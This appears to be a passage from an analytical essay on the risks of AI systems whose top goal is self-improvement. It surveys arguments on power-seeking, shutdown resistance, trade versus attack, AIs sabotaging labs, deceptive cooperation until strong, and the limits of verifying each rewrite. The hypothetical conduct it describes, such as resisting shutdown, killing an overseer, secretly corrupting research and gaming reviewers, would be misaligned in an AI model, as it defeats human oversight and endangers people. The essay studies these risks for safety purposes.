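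The premise also depends on how the AI measures improvement. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* lists an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible as an exception to the usual drives. Scoring a self-improver on performance per processor would give it something like this goal, but it might still temporarily seize a million processors to search for a more efficient design. An AI that had solved every task in a fixed test suite could not raise its score with more compute, but like the paper-clip maker, it might keep collecting resources to protect its perfect score and check that the score was real.

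Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that if your goal is to play good chess and you can't play while turned off, you should try to stay on. But a self-improver replaces itself all the time, so it has no obvious reason to protect its current version. Bostrom similarly suggests that survival as a particular program may not matter much to software that can copy and alter itself, and that keeping its goals may matter more.

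An AI whose top-level goal is to improve itself might welcome a shutdown if people were going to install faster hardware, but it would have reason to resist one that left it less capable or ended its progress. If the AI became dangerous, those are the shutdowns people would most need to carry out.

### Would anything restrain it?

The third premise is that nothing in the AI's goal counts against taking what it needs from people. Omohundro observes that the chess robot's utility function gives no negative weight to murder. If the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person.

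Thorstad thinks this kind of argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims: that power would help many agents, that they would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last gives reason to fear an existential catastrophe, and he thinks it has the least support.

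He also doubts that AI systems will be as literal-minded as Russell's cancer-curing machine. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give people tumours. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that language models apply ordinary moral considerations to the goals they are given, though a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from its behaviour when it has something to gain.

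Thorstad's objection is strong when applied to AI in general, but weaker for an unrestricted self-improver, because such an AI has no second goal that could outweigh the first. Designers could make it safer by giving it a genuine concern for fairness that could outweigh an upgrade, but then its top-level goal would no longer be to improve itself. Omohundro recommends something similar when he asks designers to put "prosocial terms" in an AI's utility function. He also wants governments to create laws and enforcement for autonomous systems.

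He doubts that a simple prohibition would work as well. In his 2008 talk, he considered giving an AI a revulsion to changing its own code, but the AI might get around this by building a separate program to do what it could not do itself. An AI has a reason to get around a rule that blocks its goal, but not to get around something it values, because that is part of the goal.

An AI has a reason to get around a rule that blocks its goal. For example, it might build a separate program to do what the rule stops it from doing itself. It doesn't have the same reason to get around something it values, because that is part of what it is trying to achieve.

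Laws can restrain an agent that doesn't care about them, as long as the penalties for breaking them are severe enough. Omohundro compares his chess robot to a human sociopath. He cites estimates that sociopaths make up 4% of the population and more than half of the people convicted of serious crimes, and notes that laws and enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. But a fine or a shutdown deters an AI only if people can impose it.

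The AI might also refrain from harming people because it would gain more from cooperation than from theft. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) lists several people who have made similar arguments. Mark Waser thinks intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade help with almost any goal. Hall expects powerful AIs to behave ethically in order to gain from trade, and Frank Tipler thinks resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would simply leave people alone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of mutualism in nature, where each species provides something of value to the other.

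Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares the expected value to an AI of trading with people and of attacking them. Suppose that trade would reliably get the AI 100 processors, while an attack would get it 1,000 if it succeeded and none if it failed. If the AI values every processor equally, it should attack when its chance of success is above 10%. If instead each tenfold increase in processors adds 10 points of value, trade is worth 20 points and a successful attack 30, so the chance has to be above 67%. An AI with diminishing returns may still want more processors without limit, but it can be much less willing to gamble for them.

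If the AI had no use for more than 100 processors, even a 99% chance of success would not be worth the risk. Shulman therefore suggests that, if reliably safe AI is not feasible, people could reduce the danger by building systems whose goals take few resources to satisfy. An AI whose goal is to keep becoming more capable is unlikely to be such a system.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a formal model to reach a similar conclusion about trade. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent use resources from one region to act in another. Suppose an AI cares about its data centre but is indifferent to some nearby farmland. Covering the farmland with solar panels takes 10 units of energy and returns 100, so the AI gains 90 units and loses nothing it values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a project returns at least as much as it uses and needs only resources the agent wasn't using,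 adding it never makes the agent's plan worse by the agent's own standards. It makes the plan better if the agent has a use for the surplus.

In this model, the agent trades only while trade brings it more than force would, and it has no reason to leave people's region alone unless it values the state of that region. Even then, the region may not be safe. But the model is simple and has no opponents who make their own plans, so it shows what an agent would have reason to do if it could, but not whether people could stop it.

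### Could it take what it needs?

People would have many ways to resist. They own the data centres, supply the electricity and repair the machines, and could use other AI systems to help. Tarsney finds that the convergence thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. The thesis may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful rivals, because seeking power there is risky and can rule out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

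That reassurance only partly applies to a self-improver. It would lose nothing it valued by giving up a quiet life, though the risk of failure would still matter to it. Critics reply that this risk should shrink over time, because the AI's purpose is to become more capable, and many of the abilities it gained would also help it overcome resistance. Omohundro expects an intelligent system to treat any barrier as a problem to work around. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that AI development speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI operates much faster than people. How far this would go is disputed.

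An AI that expected to grow stronger could also wait to attack. In the processor example, an AI that valued every processor equally would trade honestly if it had a 5% chance of winning a fight, but with the same goal it would attack if it had a 20% chance. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons could take "a sinister turn" as soon as its situation changed. Years of good behaviour by a weak self-improver would therefore be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

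Critics usually can't say exactly how an AI would defeat people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing a much stronger chess program. A person can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison is fair only if the AI is that much stronger than people. Both sides in chess also start with equal pieces, while a self-improver might start with a few rented servers against everyone else's computers, police and armies.

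The fourth premise requires more ability for some harms than for others. Disempowering humanity would take enormous power, and the argument does not establish that a self-improver would get it. Stealing money to rent more processors would take far less, so an AI could do that long before it could overpower humanity.

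## Would a more intelligent system become restrained or benevolent?

Even an AI able to take what it needs from people might hold back from improving itself, possibly because a more capable successor could endanger it. If people can't be sure that a more capable system will share their goals, the AI faces the same uncertainty about its successor. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, uses this parallel to argue that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to.

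### Why an AI might avoid improving itself

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts the standard case that advanced AI could threaten people. He then makes three claims:

1. An AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including one made by changing its own code.
2. It would probably recognise this danger before it was able to create it.
3. AIs that wanted to avoid self-improvement could cooperate to prevent it.

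"Fear" is shorthand here. Salib means that the AI would act as if it were afraid, whether or not it feels anything.

To support the first claim, Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel AI starts taking apart the hardware that the paper-clip AI runs on, and resists being stopped. Giving both AIs the same goal might not help, because if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, they would still compete. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere in the world.

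The paper-clip AI could try to avoid this rivalry by training its successor on a shared scoring formula, so that both get credit for the same paper clips. Salib thinks this would fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the first AI was rewarded for making paper clips by bending wire and came to value bending for its own sake. Its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor would score higher because it makes more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal. The first AI also couldn't simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are somewhere among billions of parameters that no one, including the AI, knows how to read.

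An AI could improve itself in some ways without retraining. It could run exact copies of itself, but the copies would compete if each copy's goals referred to itself, and large groups often behave in ways that no member wants. Faster hardware would be less risky for the AI, though Salib points out that the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether an AI holds back also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib works through the six possible orders and gives each an initial danger rating.

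| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both improve itself and align the result | Low |
| Improving, seeing the risk, aligning | Improves itself, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, seeing the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
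| Aligning, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks an AI would most likely become able to see the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to solve alignment. To see the risk, it has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it needs the same knowledge and enough skill in machine learning to go beyond the state of the art. Alignment comes last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that also has the right goals. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

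Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did. He adds that most of the dangerous orders would be good news if they were likely. For example, if aligning an AI were easier than improving one, people should manage it soon, since they can already improve AI.

The first two abilities seem to have arrived in the order Salib expected. When he wrote, GPT-4 could explain the risk argument but was not yet very good at machine learning research. Claude now leads part of that research at Anthropic, but it does so for people's purposes, so this is a poor test of what an AI pursuing its own goals would do. Salib also excludes AI tools that have no model of their own goals and that people use to improve AI, though he considers them a serious danger in their own right.

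A weakness in his argument is that an AI could see the risk and still take it. Suppose the paper-clip AI expects to make 60 million paper clips if it stays as it is. A successor would make 200 million if it shared the AI's goal and none if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal is above 30%, so the AI doesn't need to have solved alignment. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that people will soon replace the AI with a model that makes no paper clips. The AI would then expect to make only 30 million by staying as it is, so any chance above 15% would be enough.

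Salib expects people to stop running obsolete models. He treats this as a reason for AIs to hold back human research, but it also gives an AI a reason to gamble on improving itself before people replace it.

His third claim, about cooperation, is meant to show that AIs could avoid the kind of race people are in. Developers keep going partly because they expect their rivals to. AIs might be able to show each other their code, and exact copies could partly predict one another. Also, only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves at first, which would make agreement easier.

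But people would still be building new models, so Salib suggests the AIs might try to stop them as well. The AIs could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware, or produce false results that misdirected their research. This might prevent a superintelligence, but AIs that were secretly sabotaging laboratories would already be out of human control.

### Gans's economic model

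The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar argument earlier, using a formal model. His *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) starts with a "jungle" economy in which stronger agents can take everything that weaker ones own. If an AI is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything.

Gans then makes the AI pay for its strength. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources held by people of strength s. An AI that reaches strength y at a cost of c(y) is left with:

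∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

Becoming slightly stronger is worthwhile as long as f(y) is greater than c′(y), the extra resources required. For example, the AI gains if the next group of people owns 10 units of resources and overpowering them uses 6. If f(y) is greater than c′(y) at every level, and the AI has already taken enough resources for each step, it ends up with everything.

Gans reaches a different result by also assuming that an AI can improve itself only by switching on separate AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. Suppose a paper-clip AI has 100 units of steel and can make one paper clip from each. A research AI would use up 20 units but find a way to make two paper clips from each of the remaining 80, for a total of 160. A power-seeking AI would become stronger than the paper-clip AI and take all 100 units to strengthen itself further,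 leaving no paper clips. The paper-clip AI therefore switches on the research AI but not the power-seeking one.

Gans proves that, under these assumptions, no AI with a goal other than power will switch on a power-seeking AI. An AI with such a goal will still improve itself through research, but it will have to trade for resources.

The paper-clip AI might instruct the power-seeking AI to hand over whatever it took and then switch itself off. Gans doubts that this would work, because the power-seeking AI could never be certain that nobody would need it again. It might therefore stay on and keep gathering resources.

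Salib calls Gans's restrictions on how an AI can improve, and on whether it can solve alignment, "highly debatable", and tries to do without them. Gans accepts that the danger returns if a single AI can rewrite itself and still commit its later versions to its original goal. Many people mean this kind of AI when they talk about recursive self-improvement. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a shorter account for general readers, Gans concludes that the greater risk is a person giving an AI the goal of acquiring power.

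### What changes when improvement is the goal

Salib and Gans mainly discuss AIs that have a goal other than self-improvement and might improve themselves to achieve it. Neither works out what would happen if self-improvement were the top-level goal, so what follows is an inference from their arguments.

An AI that wants to make paper clips has reason to avoid building a successor that prefers staples. But suppose an AI's goal is for some AI, not necessarily itself, to be as capable as possible. It would lose nothing by building a successor that prefers staples, as long as the successor was more capable. It might not even object if the successor took it apart and used its processors. Salib's main reason for restraint almost disappears for such an AI.

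If the goal is for improvement to continue, the AI would still have some reason to care what its successor wanted, because a successor that stopped improving would be a failure. But many different goals could keep a successor improving. Because of instrumental convergence, even one devoted to making staples might improve itself for a long time to make more of them. The AI would have to avoid goals that led its successor to stop early, which is probably easier than passing on one exact goal.

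The goal could also refer to the AI itself, as Salib expects many trained goals to do. An AI with the goal of making itself more capable would treat a separate, stronger AI as a competitor for processors. It might refuse to build one but still rewrite its own code, if it counted the rewritten version as itself. It would also have a reason to obstruct other AI projects, including those run by people.

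An AI might also be cautious because of how it measures improvement. If it judged its successors by their skill at mathematics, it would avoid building one that might give up mathematics for chess. It might test each successor carefully or delay building it, which could give people more time. But it would be testing for damage to its mathematics, so a successor that was more dangerous to people could still pass.

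Gans's theorem offers little more protection. It doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is power, and an AI that measured its capability by the resources it controlled would nearly have that goal. An AI that used some other measure could still, consistent with the theorem, switch on research AIs and continue to improve. The theorem would rule out its seizing resources only if it couldn't gain power without creating a rival.

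### Would it learn to be good?

Another hope is that an AI would become more ethical as it became more intelligent. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) argues that greater intelligence often makes machines safer. Heavy industrial robots have killed people in accidents, and a more intelligent robot might react in time to save someone. Özkural also thinks that intelligence helps an agent understand ethics and choose better goals.

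He considers the usual predictions of catastrophe far-fetched, partly because they depend on a long chain of assumptions. If four independent assumptions each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only about 6%. He also points out that an AI doesn't have to be autonomous, or even an agent. A program that only answers questions can be very intelligent without pursuing anything in the world.

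These are good reasons to doubt that every advanced AI would be dangerous. They matter less for an unrestricted self-improver, because its builder would have deliberately made several of the assumptions true by creating an autonomous agent with an open-ended goal.

Learning about ethics also differs from caring about it. A successful con artist may understand well what other people value. An AI that had learned that people would object to losing a hospital's computers could use this knowledge to avoid taking them or to hide that it had taken them, and the orthogonality thesis allows for either.

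Salib considers what would follow if the thesis were false and any sufficiently intelligent agent discovered moral facts and adopted them. AI could then become aligned without anyone trying to align it. But people would benefit only if those facts matched human values, and he gives no reason to expect that such facts exist.

Özkural doesn't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI restrained or benevolent either. He considers what extremely powerful, autonomous AIs might do with different top-level goals. An AI with the goal of preserving life and culture might kill large numbers of people if they threatened the biosphere. One designed to maximise wisdom might torture people to find out how much pain they could tolerate.

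An AI told to maximise intelligence would improve itself and expand forever. Özkural doesn't think an intelligence explosion could be an end in itself. In his view, intelligence is just the ability to predict well. An AI whose only goal was to predict well would have no regard for life, and would use up the energy and matter of the solar system before spreading further "like a cancer". He thinks maximising intelligence is generally useful, but only in combination with other goals.

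He reaches this conclusion even though he dismisses most talk of AI catastrophe. He disagrees with the critics about how likely anyone is to create such an AI, but largely agrees with them about what it would do.

He suggests several remedies:

- **Selfless goals.** Instead of collecting wisdom for itself, an AI could help to build a fair society whose members become wiser together.
- **Several goals at once.** A desire to learn could be balanced by a desire to preserve life.
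- **Limited resources.** The AI would have a fixed region of space and a budget of time and energy. When these ran out, it would wait for a new command. Özkural calls such a system semi-autonomous.
- **Non-interference.** The AI would avoid physically harming other intelligent agents or interfering with what they do.
- **Attachment.** The AI would become attached to a particular person and learn by imitating them, much as a young mammal learns from a parent.

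A fixed budget is the most direct way to prevent endless expansion, if the AI can't get around it. A selfless goal is less reassuring because an AI that wanted everyone to become more intelligent, for example, might alter people's brains without their consent. The other remedies add a second goal or a rule that limits self-improvement, so the AI would no longer be an unrestricted self-improver. Özkural also admits that people can't know what a much greater intelligence would do with the rules they gave it.

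### Land's argument that intelligence will win

The philosopher Nick Land reaches almost the opposite conclusion about intelligence as an end. He thinks the only goals that matter in the long run are self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence, and that the pursuit of intelligence is the greatest of these. Most writers on AI treat all three as means to some other goal.

People often conflate three claims that each need their own argument: that AIs with this goal would defeat other AIs, that a future shaped by them would be good, and that people would be safe in it.

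Land's best-known argument adapts an older thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi can only take the pill or refuse it, and that refusing is self-defeating because it means trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing.

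A reader commenting on *Book Review Xenosystems*, Jessica Taylor's essay about Land's blog, replies that Gandhi has other options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that was less likely to change his values, and he could spend time working out what it would mean to preserve them. Taylor answers that this thinking would itself change his values. The reader is not convinced, since some people think hard about the nature of morality and decide to keep the values they have.

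Taylor rejects both the idea that goals are independent of intelligence and the idea that all intelligent minds end up with the same goal. Another commenter supports Land by comparing a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human. Curiosity and the desire for complexity seem to increase with intelligence. But all the animals in this comparison evolved, so the pattern may be better evidence about evolved minds than about minds in general.

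A 2026 restatement of Land's view relies on selection pressure instead. An AI whose goal is paper clips has to work out what counts as a paper clip each time its understanding of physics changes, and has to protect this goal while it rewrites itself. An AI whose goal is intelligence avoids both tasks, because whatever makes it more effective also serves its goal. If many AIs compete for long enough, those that value intelligence directly should therefore win.

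One objection to Land's view is that an AI built to make paper clips could pursue intelligence as a means and put off making the paper clips. If remembering its real goal uses 0.1% of its resources, a small early lead might matter much more. It might also need to win only once, if it could then prevent rivals from appearing. Land's defenders reply that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence, because the winner would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. They are probably right, but the winner could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake.

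Thinking also takes energy and time, so selection can favour simpler systems. For example, two kinds of space probe might copy themselves using energy from the stars they visit. A probe gets 100 units of energy from each star and needs 10 to make each copy. A simple probe uses 10 units for computing and makes nine copies. A cleverer one uses 40 and makes six. After five rounds of copying, one simple probe has 59,049 descendants in the latest generation, and one cleverer probe has 7,776.

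The result is reversed if the clever probe can use its intelligence to extract 200 units from each star, since it then has 160 left after computing and makes 16 copies. This illustrates the usual reply to the objection, which is that intelligence uses a lot of resources but often finds enough new ones to make up for it, as it has for humans. Clever systems might also use simple ones where those work better. But the reply holds only if there are more resources to find. If technology eventually reaches its limits, extra intelligence may become a waste, and the simplest machines able to spread could outcompete the rest.

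Those machines are also a problem for the second claim. If whatever wins is good, a galaxy full of nearly mindless copying machines would be good. Someone who values intelligence can't accept this, so they need a standard other than winning. Land offers one when he argues that a better mind would be better at solving any problem, so creating better minds should come first. But a mind can be good at solving problems without knowing which ones are worth solving. An AI might be excellent at getting more processors and have no interest in anything people would recognise as knowledge or beauty.

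The third claim has the least support, even among people sympathetic to Land. The 2026 restatement explicitly disclaims it and says that a superintelligence could be cold, dangerous and indifferent to whether people survive. Taylor thinks that something like objective morality probably exists, but that the morality superintelligent AIs converged on would not give humans particular importance. She suggests that even an AI that extended human values might take people apart and scan them into a simulation.

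If the selection argument is right, people have more reason to worry about an unrestricted self-improver. They could not rely on goal drift to make it gentler, because competition would keep favouring versions that put their own intelligence first. An AI that began with some concern for people could lose it through the same competition if that concern slowed its self-improvement.

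## Can each rewrite be checked before it is adopted?

One way to stop an AI from losing a goal over many rewrites is to reliably check each rewrite and reject those that would make the AI worse. The Gödel machine has the most ambitious check, since it must prove that a rewrite is useful before adopting it. Ren and colleagues call it the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement.

### The Gödel machine

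*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a machine that starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would be worthwhile. The proofs start from axioms, statements the machine takes as true. These describe its hardware, its initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, whatever its designers know about the environment (including probabilities), and its utility function. In the standard version, utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

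Before it switches, the machine has to prove that:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of leaving the code as it is

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose switching now would earn 100 units of reward, but waiting a day would lead to a rewrite worth 120 even after the delay. The inequality would be false, so a machine with correct axioms could not prove it. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that pass this test "globally optimal", meaning that adopting them is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find something else. They need not be the best programs possible.

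The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The first proof still covers later rewrites, because it has to take account of all the later changes that the new program makes possible. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

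The guarantee is relative to the utility function the machine is given. Schmidhuber's theorem covers any utility function that can be written formally, and the machine would replace that function only if doing so was useful by its current standard, much like Everitt's realistic agent. If its designers supplied a measure of capability, the machine would prove that each rewrite raised its expected capability, but the proofs would not cover harm to people unless the function included it. A flawless check of this kind could make a dangerous self-improver more dangerous by preventing mistakes that might otherwise have stopped it.

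The axioms can also be wrong or incomplete, and the machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such cases either. This seems to overlook that engineers often adopt changes that have done well in tests, without any proof. For a neural network with billions of parameters, a proof would need a formal description of the world that nobody knows how to write.

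### Why a system cannot trust its own proofs

Suppose a machine builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved some action safe. Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains why the machine can't act on the report alone. The machine can conclude that a proof exists, but it can't infer that the action is safe. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

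Weaver adapts this example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who derived the problem from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Researchers call it the Löbian obstacle. Let S be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Löb's theorem states that if S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true", then S can prove A itself. S can therefore vouch for a proof of A only when it is able to prove A anyway. The argument has five steps:

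1. Assume that S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Construct a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then A". Gödel's methods allow this kind of self-reference.
3. If S proved L, it could also confirm that it had proved L, and the two together would give A. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
4. Combining this with the first step, S proves "if S proves L, then A".
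5. But that sentence is L. S has therefore proved L, and A follows.

A could be any sentence, including 0 = 1, so a system that trusted all of its own proofs could prove anything and would be useless for checking rewrites. Considering only short proofs does not solve the problem by itself, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

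A parent can't get around the obstacle by checking all of its successor's proofs in advance, because the successor won't have found them yet. The parent has to trust that its future self will pursue its goals intelligently, without predicting exactly what that self will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses the term "Vingean reflection" for this kind of trust. The Gödel machine may have this problem too. It could probably prove the value of a program that did the same things faster, but proving the value of one that would act on proofs nobody had found yet would be harder.

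A parent could instead build a successor it can trust by giving it weaker axioms. But if the first system had ten extra axioms and each generation gave up one, none would be left after ten rewrites. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its parent, even though the goal is self-improvement.

### Partial solutions

The simplest fix is to program the machine so that, once it proves "A is provable", it may do whatever A would permit. Weaver shows that this leaves gaps. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. It should be allowed to act in both cases, but the rule doesn't give it permission.

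Weaver's own solution adds the idea that a sentence is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but not the reverse, and it may not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Under these rules, it can prove that all of its theorems are assertible. From "either A is true or A is provable", it can then conclude that A is assertible, and its designers can accept this as permission to act. Weaver proves that if his starting axioms for arithmetic are true, the system will never prove a false statement of arithmetic or prove that one is assertible. This assurance comes from people reasoning about the machine from outside, and it doesn't cover claims about the physical world.

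*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) removes one of the conditions that Löb's theorem needs. Its agents don't assume that they know everything they believe, an assumption that would make the theorem apply again.

In a third approach, called model polymorphism, the parent has to prove an action safe only for some number of further steps, which its proof system doesn't specify. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, led an attempt to implement this in a toy world. Creighton (2019) reports in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary software and learned more about what the proof would require.

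An AI could also assign probabilities to statements it hasn't proved, instead of requiring certainty. Abram Demski is working on a version of this. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he models human scientific progress and AI progress as two reasoners that assign probabilities in this way, and he is studying when one should trust the other.

An agent that trusts its later versions too easily has a different problem, known as the procrastination paradox. It puts a task off forever because each version expects a later one to do it. *Embedded Agency* says the results so far apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that are satisfied once they reach a certain threshold. An AI whose goal is to keep becoming more capable would have no such threshold.

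### No gate can be both sound and complete

Most gates in use don't look for proofs. They run tests or ask another model for a review. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, examine whether any automatic gate could be right about every rewrite. They treat the current agent as a program p and its proposed replacement as a program q. The true score, J(p), is how good p really is, and there may be no way to compute it. The gate, which they call a certifier, is a program V that always reaches a decision: V(p, q) is 1 if it accepts q as a replacement for p, and 0 if it rejects q. Two properties would make it ideal:

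- **Soundness:** if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts a rewrite that isn't an improvement.
- **Completeness:** if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate never rejects an improvement.

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can have both properties for all programs, even with a very simple score. In their proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score J(p) is 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on (p, q) and does the opposite of what the gate's decision calls for.

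| Gate's decision | What q outputs | J(q) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate accepted a rewrite that is no better, so it isn't sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete |

The candidate, q, is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. To behave this way, q has to run the gate on its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, guarantees that such a program exists. It always finishes, because the gate does. Moser and colleagues have formalised their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

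The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as programs can reach at least two levels that can be compared. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that it is close to Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no program can correctly answer every question of this kind about what other programs do. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate program that uses the gate to defeat it. A real AI could do something similar by learning to predict what its reviewers will accept.

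Searching for improvements might be easier than judging every candidate. The gate would only have to return one improvement from a list whenever the list contained one, and it could read the code that generated the list. Moser and colleagues defeat this gate with a list in which the first program is q and every other entry is a copy of p. The program q outputs 0 if the gate chooses it and 1 if it doesn't. If the gate chooses q, then q is no better than p. If the gate chooses a copy of p or reports that it found nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

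Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either. Suppose it flips, say, ten coins and has at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each candidate. A second program could work through all 1,024 possible outcomes, calculate the gate's exact chance of accepting, and accept if that chance was at least one half. The second program would always be right without using any coins, which the theorem rules out.

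Hiding the gate's code is more useful in practice. The candidate that would defeat the gate still exists, but an AI that can't see the code can't construct it directly. Moser and colleagues warn that this protection weakens as the AI learns from past decisions and reviewers' comments. An unrestricted self-improver could also read the code, because it would have access to every part of its own gate.

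### Time limits and a slow decline

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the amount of testing. The gate tests at most B proposals and runs each for at most T steps, scoring a program 0 if it hasn't succeeded by then. They similarly limit the time spent generating each proposal. The gate can now test everything within these limits, so it never accepts a program with a lower or equal measured score and never misses one with a higher score.

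The trick with q fails here because q can't finish running the gate within its step limit. With 50 proposals limited to 1,000 steps each, testing them all could take more than 50,000 steps, but q is allowed only 1,000, so it runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can change, as long as the gate can work them out in advance.

These guarantees concern the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of rewrites in which each rewrite has this effect. Suppose the first agent can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Each rewrite makes the agent fast at one more task but unable to do another.

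| Rewrites adopted | Tasks solved within the limit (measured score) | Tasks solved in any amount of time (true score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate works perfectly by its own standard at every step, but the agent ends up able to solve half as many tasks. Nobody has tampered with the score, and the candidates aren't trying to fool the gate. The example depends on the true score ignoring speed. If each slow answer took a year, many users would prefer the last agent to the first. But the same thing could happen with any quality that shows up only after the test ends, such as whether a program still works after a month of use.

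Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the decline could be if the AI adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

### Cautious gates

The theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete for all programs, meaning one that accepts every real improvement and nothing else. A gate can still be sound if it misses some improvements. One that rejects everything is sound, and so is one that accepts 200 out of 1,000 real improvements and nothing else. An AI with the second gate could still improve a great deal.

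One way to build such a gate is to accept only rewrites that come with a proof. If the proof system is reliable, the gate is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it will miss infinitely many improvements. It could still accept infinitely many others, just as someone who skips every odd number never runs out of even ones. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often a real test suite will fail on ordinary rewrites.

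Another cautious approach is to require statistical evidence instead of proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests each proposed change on fresh data and limits the total chance of ever adopting one that isn't an improvement. If that limit is 5%, the first test might allow a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many tests there are. In one set of simulations, a quick screening test used alone let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs.

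This kind of check needs a lot of evidence. By their formula, about 236,000 paired comparisons are enough to give a one-percentage-point improvement a 90% chance of passing the first test, and about 503,000 are enough for the hundredth. A better test might need fewer. Their guarantee also requires a protected gate, so the AI must not be able to rewrite the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error budget it has used, which restricts how it can change itself.

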